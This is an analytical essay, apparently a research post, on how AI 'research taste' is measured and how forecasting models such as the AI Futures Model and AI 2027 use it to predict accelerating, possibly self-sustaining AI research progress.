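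The calculation also treats a saving in compute as an equal gain in research speed. That is reasonable for *TasteVal*, where experiments run one after another, but in a large laboratory better taste might speed up research only as much as a larger cluster would. The AI Futures Model gives extra compute an exponent of at most 0.65. With an exponent of 0.65, a doubling of taste would take about 7 points, which is not much faster than Kokotajlo assumes.

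Jaffe and Sherburn also apply their trend to an economic model of self-improving AI by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues. In that model, progress sustains itself if each point on the capabilities index raises research effort by more than about 15%. The original estimate, which left out research taste, was about 9%. With taste included, most of the plausible range is above the threshold, provided AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, at most the upper half of the range is above the threshold, and none of it is once experiments exceed about 30% of spending.

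### Experts often disagree about proposals

In *TasteVal*, someone else has chosen the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies the choice itself. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored 135 research proposals written by AI. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before these discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made with strong confidence. The 77% estimate for the finished benchmark covers only fairly clear cases, in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

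Low agreement does not mean that the researchers' judgement was equally poor. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with the same probability, p, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 53% implies that each researcher is right 62% of the time, and a rate of 68% implies 80%. These accuracy estimates would be too high if researchers follow the same mistaken fashions, because they would then agree on wrong answers. Nobody can tell how often that happens unless the proposals are carried out.

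Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work. More care would fix many of these errors. Another 23% arose because the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, and a further 21% because they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

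Differing expectations are the closest of these to differences in taste, since an experiment could prove one person right. But *TASTE* measures only agreement, so it cannot show how much better the best judge is than the median judge.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar problem in political science. They had 19 AI models propose studies of American politics, and asked graders, some of them doctoral students and others AI systems, to compare these with summaries of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. The graders did not know which was which. They usually preferred the study designs of models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but often considered the models' questions much less valuable.

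The human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of the questions. Hall and Myers suggest that quality may not be a meaningful concept in a field like theirs, in which case AI has no clear target. Alternatively, good questions may exist but doctoral students cannot reliably recognise them. The comparison of designs also has a weakness, because many of Snyder's papers were decades old and methods have improved since then.

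A third approach uses no graders. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The agents matched people in broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. Publication is a more objective standard than a grader's opinion, but it rewards predicting what other researchers will do. An agent would get no credit for an excellent idea that nobody published that year.

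### What a fixed problem leaves out

*TasteVal* also offers little opportunity for invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort the final submissions by how much they departed from published work. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned an existing method, 72% combined existing methods and 8% changed the structure of one. Neither the experts nor the AI systems submitted anything with a truly new component. A researcher whose main strength was original ideas might therefore have looked no better than one who was good at combining known ideas.

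The tasks also give quick feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and someone who can run 49 experiments can recover from many bad choices. A laboratory planning a months-long training run has far fewer chances to correct its mistakes. Differences in judgement would probably matter more there, although luck would matter more too.

The largest omission from same-problem comparisons is how well researchers choose problems. Suppose the best researchers showed 3.7 times the median researcher's taste on a test with fixed problems, and skill at choosing problems varied just as much but independently. The variances of the two skills would add, giving a combined σ of about 0.60 and a top-to-median ratio of 6.4. If the same people were best at both, the ratio would be 13.7 (3.7²).

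If skill at choosing problems is independent of taste on fixed problems, an AI system with 3.3 times the median researcher's taste on fixed problems but only median skill at choosing problems would have about half the overall taste of the best human researcher.

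## What better researchers do for a whole laboratory

Each expert Jaffe and Sherburn tested controlled one processor and made every decision about how to use it. Researchers in a laboratory share compute for experiments, and many work on priorities someone else set. So replacing them all with people who have 3.7 times the median researcher's taste might not make the laboratory 3.7 times as productive. The gain depends on who already makes the important decisions and how far better decisions can make up for limited compute.

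### From a mixed staff to the best

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, the gap between a company with only median researchers and one with only the best was 6.25-fold. They assumed that raising today's mixed staff to the level of the best would capture half of that gap in log terms, which gives the factor of 2.5 used in AI 2027. They do not explain why they chose half.

A simple average would give a much larger gain. In a lognormal distribution, a few very productive people pull the mean above the median:

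mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

A ratio of 6.25 between the best and the median corresponds to a σ of 0.59, which puts the mean only 19% above the median. Moving from the mean to the level of the best is therefore a factor of 5.2 (6.25/1.19). For the factor to be only 2.5, the company must already progress 2.5 times as fast as an all-median company, which requires its best people to have influence far beyond their share of the staff. This would happen if people at the very top made about a quarter of the decisions and average staff made the rest.

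The choice of factor makes a large difference to the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 26 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) includes the factor of 2.5. Using 5.2 instead would raise the multiplier to about 55. If the best person already guided every decision, bringing everyone else up to that level would add nothing, so the factor would be 1 and the multiplier about 10. Their 90% interval for the factor, 1.25 to 5, covers most of the range from 1 to 5.2.

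The adjustment applies only once. After the SAR, AI does all the research, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that any further improvement in its taste improves every decision.

### Averaging everyone's taste

The AI Futures Model sets a laboratory's taste equal to the mean taste of its researchers. With σ at 0.42, the mean is 1.09 times the median, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median taste. Replacing everyone with researchers at that percentile would raise the laboratory's taste by a factor of 3.4 (3.7/1.09). A SAR would raise it by the same factor, because *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines a SAR as having the effect of raising every human researcher to the level of the top one.

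Before AI reaches that level, it replaces only the people it surpasses. The table shows how much mean taste would rise if AI took over the work of everyone below its level, with σ = 0.42.

| Share of human researchers that AI surpasses | Rise in the laboratory's mean taste |
|---|---|
| 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 84% | 46% |
| 98% | 114% |
| 99.9% | 238% |

AI with the taste of a median researcher therefore provides a gain of only 12%, even though it has replaced half the staff. Most of the gain comes as AI surpasses the strongest researchers.

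Averaging also gives each researcher very little influence. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, replacing the best researcher with a median one would lower mean taste by 0.25%. At a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on experiments, an extra $25 million of compute could make up for that loss if progress rose in proportion to compute. Epoch AI estimates a star's pay at about $30 million, which is close to this. The $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered would imply about four times as much influence, although pay also reflects many things other than taste.

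### When the best people set the direction

METR researcher Thomas Kwa objected to averaging researchers' taste in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Kwa thought the top 0.3% of researchers probably add more than their numerical share to a laboratory's taste, even when each is counted at 3.7 times the median, because they can set research directions for others.

Lifland replied that the smallest fix would be to replace the mean with another way of combining people's taste, which the developers had planned to do but hadn't had time for. A more faithful version would be complicated, because it would have to track the experiment compute that each human and AI controls. Lifland added that the model leaves out ways human and AI taste might complement each other.

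A rough version of Kwa's point needs only one extra number, the share of experiment compute that the best researcher directs. Suppose that researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and researchers of average taste direct the rest.

| Share of compute guided by the best researcher | Gain from making everyone as good as the best |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.4 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times |
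| 25% | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times |
| 100% | None |

In a real laboratory, the research director's judgment presumably guides some of the work but not all of it. A director can decide that a team should work on a new training method, but can't read every result or choose every follow-up experiment. Copies of an AI system would not have this limit on their attention, so even a laboratory with an excellent director could gain from them.

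If the best researchers have most of the influence in a laboratory, the gains from AI would also come later. AI adds a little to a laboratory that averages its researchers' taste as soon as it surpasses the weakest of them, but if one person directs everything, AI doesn't improve the laboratory's taste until it surpasses that person. A forecaster who wrongly assumes averaging would therefore expect too much from AI with the taste of a median researcher.

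However, the disagreement between Kwa and Lifland matters little to whether a taste-only singularity happens, because once AI surpasses every human, the laboratory's taste is the AI's taste under either rule for combining human judgements. The choice of rule affects the size of the jump up to that point, and therefore when AI reaches it.

### Competing for the same good ideas

Both rules assume that one researcher's good choice does not use up an opportunity that another would have taken. Suppose ten researchers each run one of 20 possible experiments, which are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 points. Someone who chooses at random gets 10.5 points on average, while someone with perfect judgement and first choice gets 20, or 1.9 times as much. If all ten have perfect judgement and avoid duplication, they run the ten best experiments and average 15.5 points, which is only about 1.5 times the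 random average.

A successful experiment can also suggest new ones, which would replenish the list and reduce this effect. In early 2024, Lifland built a model that included a pool of experiments of different lengths and values, which could represent this kind of competition. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach was promising but did not find time to explore it in detail.

### Copies share blind spots

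Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish between raising everyone to the level of the best researcher and filling the company with copies of that researcher. Different people can catch one another's mistakes, whereas copies tend to miss the same things. They "wildly guess" that this overlap multiplies research speed by between 0.28 and 0.95, although their summary table gives the lower end as 0.25.

An invented example shows why the penalty could be large. Suppose there are ten promising research directions, and an ordinary researcher has a 40% chance of noticing each one. Five ordinary researchers with independent views would together notice about nine of the ten. An excellent researcher notices six, but five perfect copies of that researcher would all notice the same six. Five excellent researchers with independent views would notice nearly all ten.

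AI copies would be somewhat less alike, since they could read different results or take opposite sides in a debate. A SAR must, by definition, have expertise varied enough to match top researchers in different specialities. Kokotajlo and Lifland still subtract something for blind spots, and they expect the problem to be much smaller in coding, where their range is 0.8 to 1.

The penalty cancels most of the gain from better researchers, so a forecast that applied the human ratio without it would overstate the gain. The middle of the penalty's range is about 0.5, and multiplying it by 2.5 leaves a net gain of about 25% over the present staff, before counting the AI's speed and numbers. At the lower end of the range, a company of copies would have only about 60% to 70% of the present staff's research quality. At the upper end, it would have 2.4 times as much.

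Some evidence suggests that AI systems run out of ideas sooner than a varied group of people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people have worked to improve. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and they may have stopped because they lacked ability rather than variety.

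Human research provides a weaker parallel. After star scientists died, outsiders entered their fields with ideas from elsewhere that became influential. A laboratory where one person sets every direction could have the same weakness, even if its employees are all different people.

### The return to better AI researchers

Cunningham and colleagues approach the value of research quality from another direction, by asking how many extra AI researchers a better AI researcher is worth. They define the effective number of AI researchers as

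N = K × C^γ

K is inference compute, the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and so represents their quantity. C is their capability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as e raised to the AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The exponent γ is the return to quality, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. One more point on the index multiplies C by e, or about 2.7, and N by e^γ, so it is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies.

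Cunningham and colleagues derive this range from a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson, not from studies of human researchers. The report is about how far AI developers can trade computing power for training a model against computing power for running it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date and comes from dividing results of two studies, which used different tasks and generations of AI models. The estimate also measures general capability, including coding, rather than taste in particular.

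The effect on research effort is smaller than the effect on N, because AI researchers are only one of several inputs. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much a little more of it would help. With a fifth of the budget going to AI researchers, 10% more of them would raise total research effort by about 2%. The gain in research effort per index point is therefore

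γ × (AI researchers' share of research spending)

If AI researchers account for 20% of spending, each point raises research effort by 3% to 6%. Even if γ were 0.3, they would have to account for at least half of spending to reach the 15% needed for self-sustaining progress. Laboratories do not publish this share.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the gain per index point directly. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. AI systems had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, that would require AI researchers to account for 29% to 58% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on AI researchers is still low compared with spending on people and experiments. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely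 too high, which would explain the mismatch.

### What taste multiplies

This approach and the AI Futures Model differ mainly in which inputs become more productive when research improves. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies the combined output of coders and experiments. Doubling both coding labour and experiment compute raises research effort by only 41% to 57%, so doubling taste has the same effect as increasing both three- to fourfold.

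Other models count, or could count, better judgement as more labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines research compute and cognitive labour into a single measure of research effort, then allows for a further loss when many researchers work in parallel. If better judgement counts as extra cognitive labour in this equation, the value of that judgement depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure this as inconclusive.

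Jaffe and Sherburn's definition is between the two, because it treats taste as a multiplier on experiment compute. The table applies each treatment to the 3.4-fold rise in mean taste, assuming that half of research spending goes to experiments and a third to people. The one-third figure matches an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the cost of training AI models.

| What taste multiplies | Gain in research effort from 3.4 times the taste |
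|---|---|
| All research effort | 3.4 times |
| Experiment compute | 1.8 times |
| Human labour | 1.5 times |

Spending shares are reliable only for small changes, so the lower two figures are rough. If compute and labour are poor substitutes, these figures are too high, because the other inputs would limit research more and more as taste improved.

Treating taste as ordinary labour probably undervalues it. A laboratory's spending shows how much it values one more researcher or AI copy, not how much it would value better judgement in every experiment. The data behind γ may also undervalue taste, because they come from settings where extra computing could make up for a weaker model, but more attempts are a poor substitute for taste when each one requires an expensive experiment.

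Treating taste as a multiplier on experiment compute is closest to the only direct measurement, which is of compute saved on one processor. Treating it as a multiplier on everything probably overvalues it. If we also assume that the best researcher already guides a quarter of the compute, replacing the whole staff with researchers as good as the best would multiply taste by 2.1 rather than 3.4, and research effort by about 1.5 rather than 1.8.

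### Whether the models agree

The two models can still give similar results for improvements in AI. In the AI Futures Model's median case, doubling effective compute raises AI's taste by 19%, which has the same effect as 30% to 41% more coders and compute. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the same doubling adds about 4.5 points to an AI system's index score and makes the system's labour worth 2.0 to 3.9 times as much. This would also raise research effort by 30% to 41% if AI labour made up 20% to 51% of research spending. Such shares are possible in a heavily automated laboratory, so a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 does not contradict the taste multiplier.

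The models differ more in how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and software efficiency both triple each year, so doubling the inputs eventually doubles efficiency. After allowing for diminishing returns to coders and compute, the AI Futures Model implies about 1.6 to 2.1 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold each year. Using that estimate in their model would give 2.1 doublings and lower the threshold for self-sustaining progress from 15% per index point to about 7%, which is below their own 9% estimate. A forecast can therefore change from slowing to accelerating progress even if the assumed value of better researchers stays the same.

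In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration of the model "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress its most uncertain link, and they leave research taste for future work. They suggest a randomised trial to measure how much more productive researchers become with a more capable AI system. A laboratory could adapt this trial to measure taste by giving comparable teams the same compute and coding agents, but randomly assigning each team a stronger or weaker AI system to choose its experiments.

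## Extending the human range beyond the best human

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has, by definition, far better research taste than any human. Data on humans cannot show directly whether such taste is possible, but Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the shape of the human distribution gives a hint.

The argument starts from the impression that research taste is heavy-tailed, with a few people far above the rest and no sign that differences shrink near the top, as they would if the best people were close to a limit. It then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. A pyramid that has stood for millennia, for example, will probably stand for millennia more. By a "hand-wavy version of the same principle", the best possible human may be about as far above today's top researchers as those researchers are above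 their more ordinary peers.

On this reasoning, a thousand or a million Earths would contain somebody with perhaps 10 times the taste of the best researcher on ours, which is roughly the level of a SIAR. Human brains are also a tiny part of the range of possible minds, since AI developers can change a system's size, architecture and learning method. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expect AI at the limits of intelligence to be at least 1,000 times as good as the best humans at selecting experiments. They call the argument highly speculative and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

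*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* also argues that the best researchers have almost the same brain size, experience and genes as researchers at the 90th percentile, yet perhaps ten times the taste. If such small differences matter so much, it would be surprising if a mind up to a thousand times larger or more experienced could have only ten times better taste.

But small causes can also produce large differences in a population that is close to a limit. If most people fall short of the same design in many small ways, the best researchers have the fewest faults, and the limit is a person with none. Zener's curve for the Los Alamos laboratory has such a limit, because it multiplies three abilities that each have a maximum. Drawing from a larger human population would then help very little. An AI system with a different design might still exceed the human maximums, and one with twice the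 maximum in all three abilities would produce eight times as much as the best possible human.

### The best of a thousand Earths

The claim about extra Earths is easy to check for any given distribution of taste. Suppose that our Earth has 1,000 researchers in the relevant group, so that a thousand Earths have a million. On a bell curve, the one-in-a-million level is 4.75 standard deviations above the median, compared with 3.09 for one in a thousand. If taste is lognormal with the AI Futures Model's σ of 0.42, the best researcher's taste rises by a factor of

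e^(0.42 × (4.75 − 3.09)) = 2.0

Under this distribution, the best researcher across a million Earths would be 3.4 times as good as our best, and the best across a trillion Earths would be about 8 times as good. Finding someone 10 times as good would take more than a hundred trillion Earths. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes a hypothetical population trillions of times larger than ours, which is much closer to that requirement than a million Earths.

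The result is very different for a power law, in which the best of N researchers improves in proportion to N^(1/α), where α is the power. With a thousand Earths instead of one, the best researcher would be 10 times as good if α is 3, and 1,000 times as good if α is 1, as in Lotka's law for scientific papers.

| Distribution of taste | Improvement in the best researcher, 1,000 Earths | Improvement in the best researcher, 1,000,000 Earths |
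|---|---|---|
| Zener's three factors with ceilings | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Exponential | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.42 (top-to-median ratio 3.7) | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.80 (ratio 12) | 3.8 | 10 |
| Power law, α = 4.75 (ratio 3.7) | 4.3 | 18 |
| Power law, α = 3 (ratio 8) | 10 | 100 |
| Power law, α = 1 (ratio 500) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Two of these distributions, a lognormal and a power law, put the one-in-a-thousand researcher at 3.7 times the median. For a million Earths, however, the lognormal gives a factor of 3.4 and the power law gives 18. Among people on one Earth, the two differ most usefully at the 90th percentile, where a researcher has 1.7 times the median taste under the lognormal and 1.4 times under the power law. Surveys of eight and twelve people are too small to detect that difference. Publication records fit a lognormal or a curve with a cutoff better than a pure power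 law, which makes the largest figures in the table unlikely, but papers are only indirect evidence of taste.

A group of 1,000 is closer in size to one company than to the world's population of AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best researchers have roughly 9 to 30 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. If there are 100,000 AI researchers and their taste is lognormally distributed, the best researcher from a thousand Earths would have 2 to 3 times the taste of the best from one Earth, and the best from a million Earths would have 3.5 to 7 times. The tenfold figure is therefore optimistic for a million Earths and hard to defend for a thousand, unless the distribution has a heavier tail than a lognormal.

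### What Lindy's law assumes

Lindy's law is reasonable for a pyramid because people see it at a random point in its existence. That point is as likely to fall in the first half as in the second, so there is an even chance that the pyramid will last at least as long as it already has. The same reasoning does not apply to research taste, because the best human researcher is not a random point between no taste and the highest possible taste.

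Lindy's law also fits some distributions much better than others. In a power law, half of the people above any given level exceed it by at least a fixed percentage. In an exponential distribution, half exceed it by at least a fixed amount, which is a smaller percentage of a higher level. Applying Lindy's law to taste therefore comes close to assuming the heavy tail that the argument depends on.

Even if the law applies, the right size for the next step is unclear. The AI 2027 survey put the gap in taste within a company at 3.25-fold, and reaching 10-fold takes two more steps of that size. A single 10-fold step requires comparing the best researchers with ordinary AI researchers around the world.

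Kokotajlo and Lifland are confident only that the best taste measured in a human is probably not the limit. That is plausible, since evolution did not select humans for their ability to do AI research. But their claim would be true whether the limit was 1.2 or 1,000 times the best human's taste.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses Lindy's law more cautiously, as a reason to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it already has. The human data on taste reach about three standard deviations above the median, so the same rule would justify extending the relationship between standard deviations and taste by another three, which gives one more factor of 3.7. A SIAR is six standard deviations above the best human, about twice as far as this extension reaches.

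### Nine standard deviations

A SIAR is therefore about nine standard deviations above the median researcher. In a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Thomas Kwa doubted that anyone knows what this would mean. The model's formula gives someone at that level about 50 times the median researcher's taste (3.7³). Kwa had no idea whether such a person could find research ideas 50 times as good.

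Studying people could not answer this, because only about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median. A standard deviation describes how rare a level of taste is among humans, but above the human range there is nobody to count, so "one standard deviation better" means only "1.53 times the taste". The developers therefore answer Kwa's question by assuming that AI's taste will keep multiplying by 1.53 at regular intervals.

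*Pseudocode for the model*, a set of notes on an earlier takeoff model, raises the same problem. It lists "crossing the human range" as one possible measure of AI progress, but says it is unclear what happens once AI is better than the best human. The notes suggest that progress might then be measured by how many copies of that person the AI outperforms. This measure would still have a meaning above the human range, although many copies of a researcher may miss what one better researcher would see.

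The regular intervals come from the taste slope, which the developers based on AI's progress in other skills. In their median case of December 2025, each doubling of effective compute raises AI's research taste by about 0.41 human standard deviations. Going from the median researcher to the best takes between seven and eight doublings, or about 200 times the effective compute. Going from the best researcher to a SIAR takes about 15 more, or nearly 40,000 times the effective compute.

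This is reasonable evidence about when AI will match the best researchers, if taste behaves like the other skills, but weaker evidence about progress beyond that level. Progress might slow there because AI systems learn a great deal from what human experts have written, and there are no examples from researchers better than the best human. It might also speed up, because an AI system with better taste than anyone before it could find valuable ideas that everyone had missed. Comparing the tenth-best human researcher with the best might show whether this advantage grows near the top.

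Lifland replied to Kwa that the model limits taste, so taste grows more slowly in practice than the exponential formula implies. Lifland considers the exponential a good approximation around the human range and cited the survey of twelve people. Their answers cover only the first three of Kwa's nine standard deviations.

### Where the limit might be

The developers have to choose a limit by judgement, because no human data come near it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that the limits of intelligence usually delay superintelligence only somewhat. That is true only if the limit is high enough, because a low one would start to slow progress almost immediately.

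Suppose taste follows a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens out towards a maximum. When AI reaches a tenth of the maximum, its taste grows 10% more slowly with each doubling of effective compute than it would without a limit. With Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings and December's β, a slowdown of 16% is enough to stop better taste from accelerating progress by itself. AI reaches that point at 160 times the best human's taste if the maximum is 1,000 times the best human's, or at 1.6 times if the maximum is 10 times.

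The maximum taste can also be guessed from estimates of how much AI software can improve. In the median case of December 2025, taste rises with effective compute to the power of 0.248. Forethought considers an AI system that can automate AI research and took 10^28 arithmetic operations to train. It estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Software that efficient would allow roughly ten times (10,000^0.248) the taste of the system that first automated research. Forethought expects further gains from better data and from learning algorithms better than the brain's.

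Other forecasters set widely different limits on software improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Epoch AI's GATE model of AI automation caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its present level by default, which they consider far too low. An earlier model by Tom Davidson allows a trillionfold improvement, which would multiply taste by about 950. This is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's own figure of 1,000, but the two are not directly comparable, because Davidson's limit is relative to the software that existed when he made the model, when AI had not yet matched the best human researchers.

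The conversion also depends heavily on how fast taste improves. A thousandfold improvement in taste requires more than a trillionfold improvement in software in the median case, but only about a hundred-millionfold one at Kokotajlo's faster rate. Neither calculation shows that so much improvement is possible.

### Chess and other skills

In chess, the best humans are clearly far below the limit of possible skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. The programs' advantage is infinite if it is measured by how much longer a human would need to match them.

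They expect something similar in research, with AI eventually making discoveries that human civilisation would never have made. In some fields, its speedup over humans would therefore have no finite value. This partly explains why the AI 2027 scenario shows a progress multiplier of 1,000,000 by 2035. They suggest treating such a figure as a rough average of fields where AI is 1,000 times faster and fields where no amount of human time would be enough.

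Other skills have little or no room above the human range. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no statistician can predict a fair coin flip better than a child. Research taste may be closer to chess than to either of these, but a chess program can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately, whereas AI experiments take time and money.

A reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* suggests that developers could train AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, both small and large, which is more than any human could study in a lifetime. The AI could then skip experiments whose results it could predict and run those likely to teach it most. This training might produce judgement well above the human level on familiar kinds of experiment, though it is less clear that it would help with entirely new ones.

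Several AI systems have outscored experts on the only direct test of taste, which confirms that there is some room to improve on the taste of good human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn designed its tasks so that the best achievable score is far above an expert's. On most of the tasks, the limit is a theoretical property of the data. For example, text is always partly unpredictable, even to a perfect language model.

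Even so, a test like this could not show a thousandfold advantage in compute. The experts in the baseline ran an average of 49 experiments per attempt. A perfect judge would still have to run at least one, so if all experiments were equally long, its advantage would be at most about 49-fold. A multiplier of 1,000 is possible only on problems where the best human would need at least a thousand experiments or would never find the answer.

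### How much better judgement can gain

The value of good judgement depends on how much the available experiments differ. The model in *Pseudocode for the model* has a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, with values drawn from a lognormal distribution. A team with a taste of 1 runs a random experiment. A team with a taste of 10 considers ten random experiments and runs the one with the highest value for the time it takes.

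The table shows what this rule implies if all experiments take equally long. A random choice has a typical value of 1.

| Experiments considered | Typical value of the best one, log spread of values 0.5 | Typical value of the best one, log spread of values 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 24 |
| 10,000 (the whole pool) | 6.7 | 45 |

If the log spread is 1.0, even a perfect judge who compares the whole pool gets only 45 times the value of a random choice. The log spread would have to be at least 1.8 for that judge to get 1,000 times the value. It would have to be larger still for a perfect judge to be 1,000 times as good as the best human, because the best human already does better than chance.

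Nobody can know an experiment's value exactly before running it, which reduces these gains. One AI company researcher raised this objection in a 2024 interview. Suppose the log spread of values is 1.0, but three-quarters of the variance is unpredictable. The spread is the square root of the variance, so the predictable part has a log spread of only 0.5. Even a perfect judge would then gain no more than the table's middle column shows, and the maximum would fall from 45 to 6.7.

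Some of what looks like noise to a human may be predictable to a better researcher. But repeated runs of the same program can differ purely by chance, and halving the resulting error in their average takes four times as many runs, however good the researcher's taste is. *You can't skip exploration* warns that people make mistakes about research when they confuse learning with exploring. A system could learn everything in the existing literature and still have to run an experiment to find out something nobody has recorded.

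Better taste also cannot remove every delay. Brendan Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) allows for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. In a quarter of simulations, it sets a minimum of six months between the full automation of coding and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The main weakness of the pool calculation is that it assumes researchers choose from a fixed list. Someone with excellent taste may think of an experiment better than all 10,000, and its result may suggest others that nobody could have proposed before. Although noise limits the gain from each choice, it doesn't cap the total gain from a long series of good choices.
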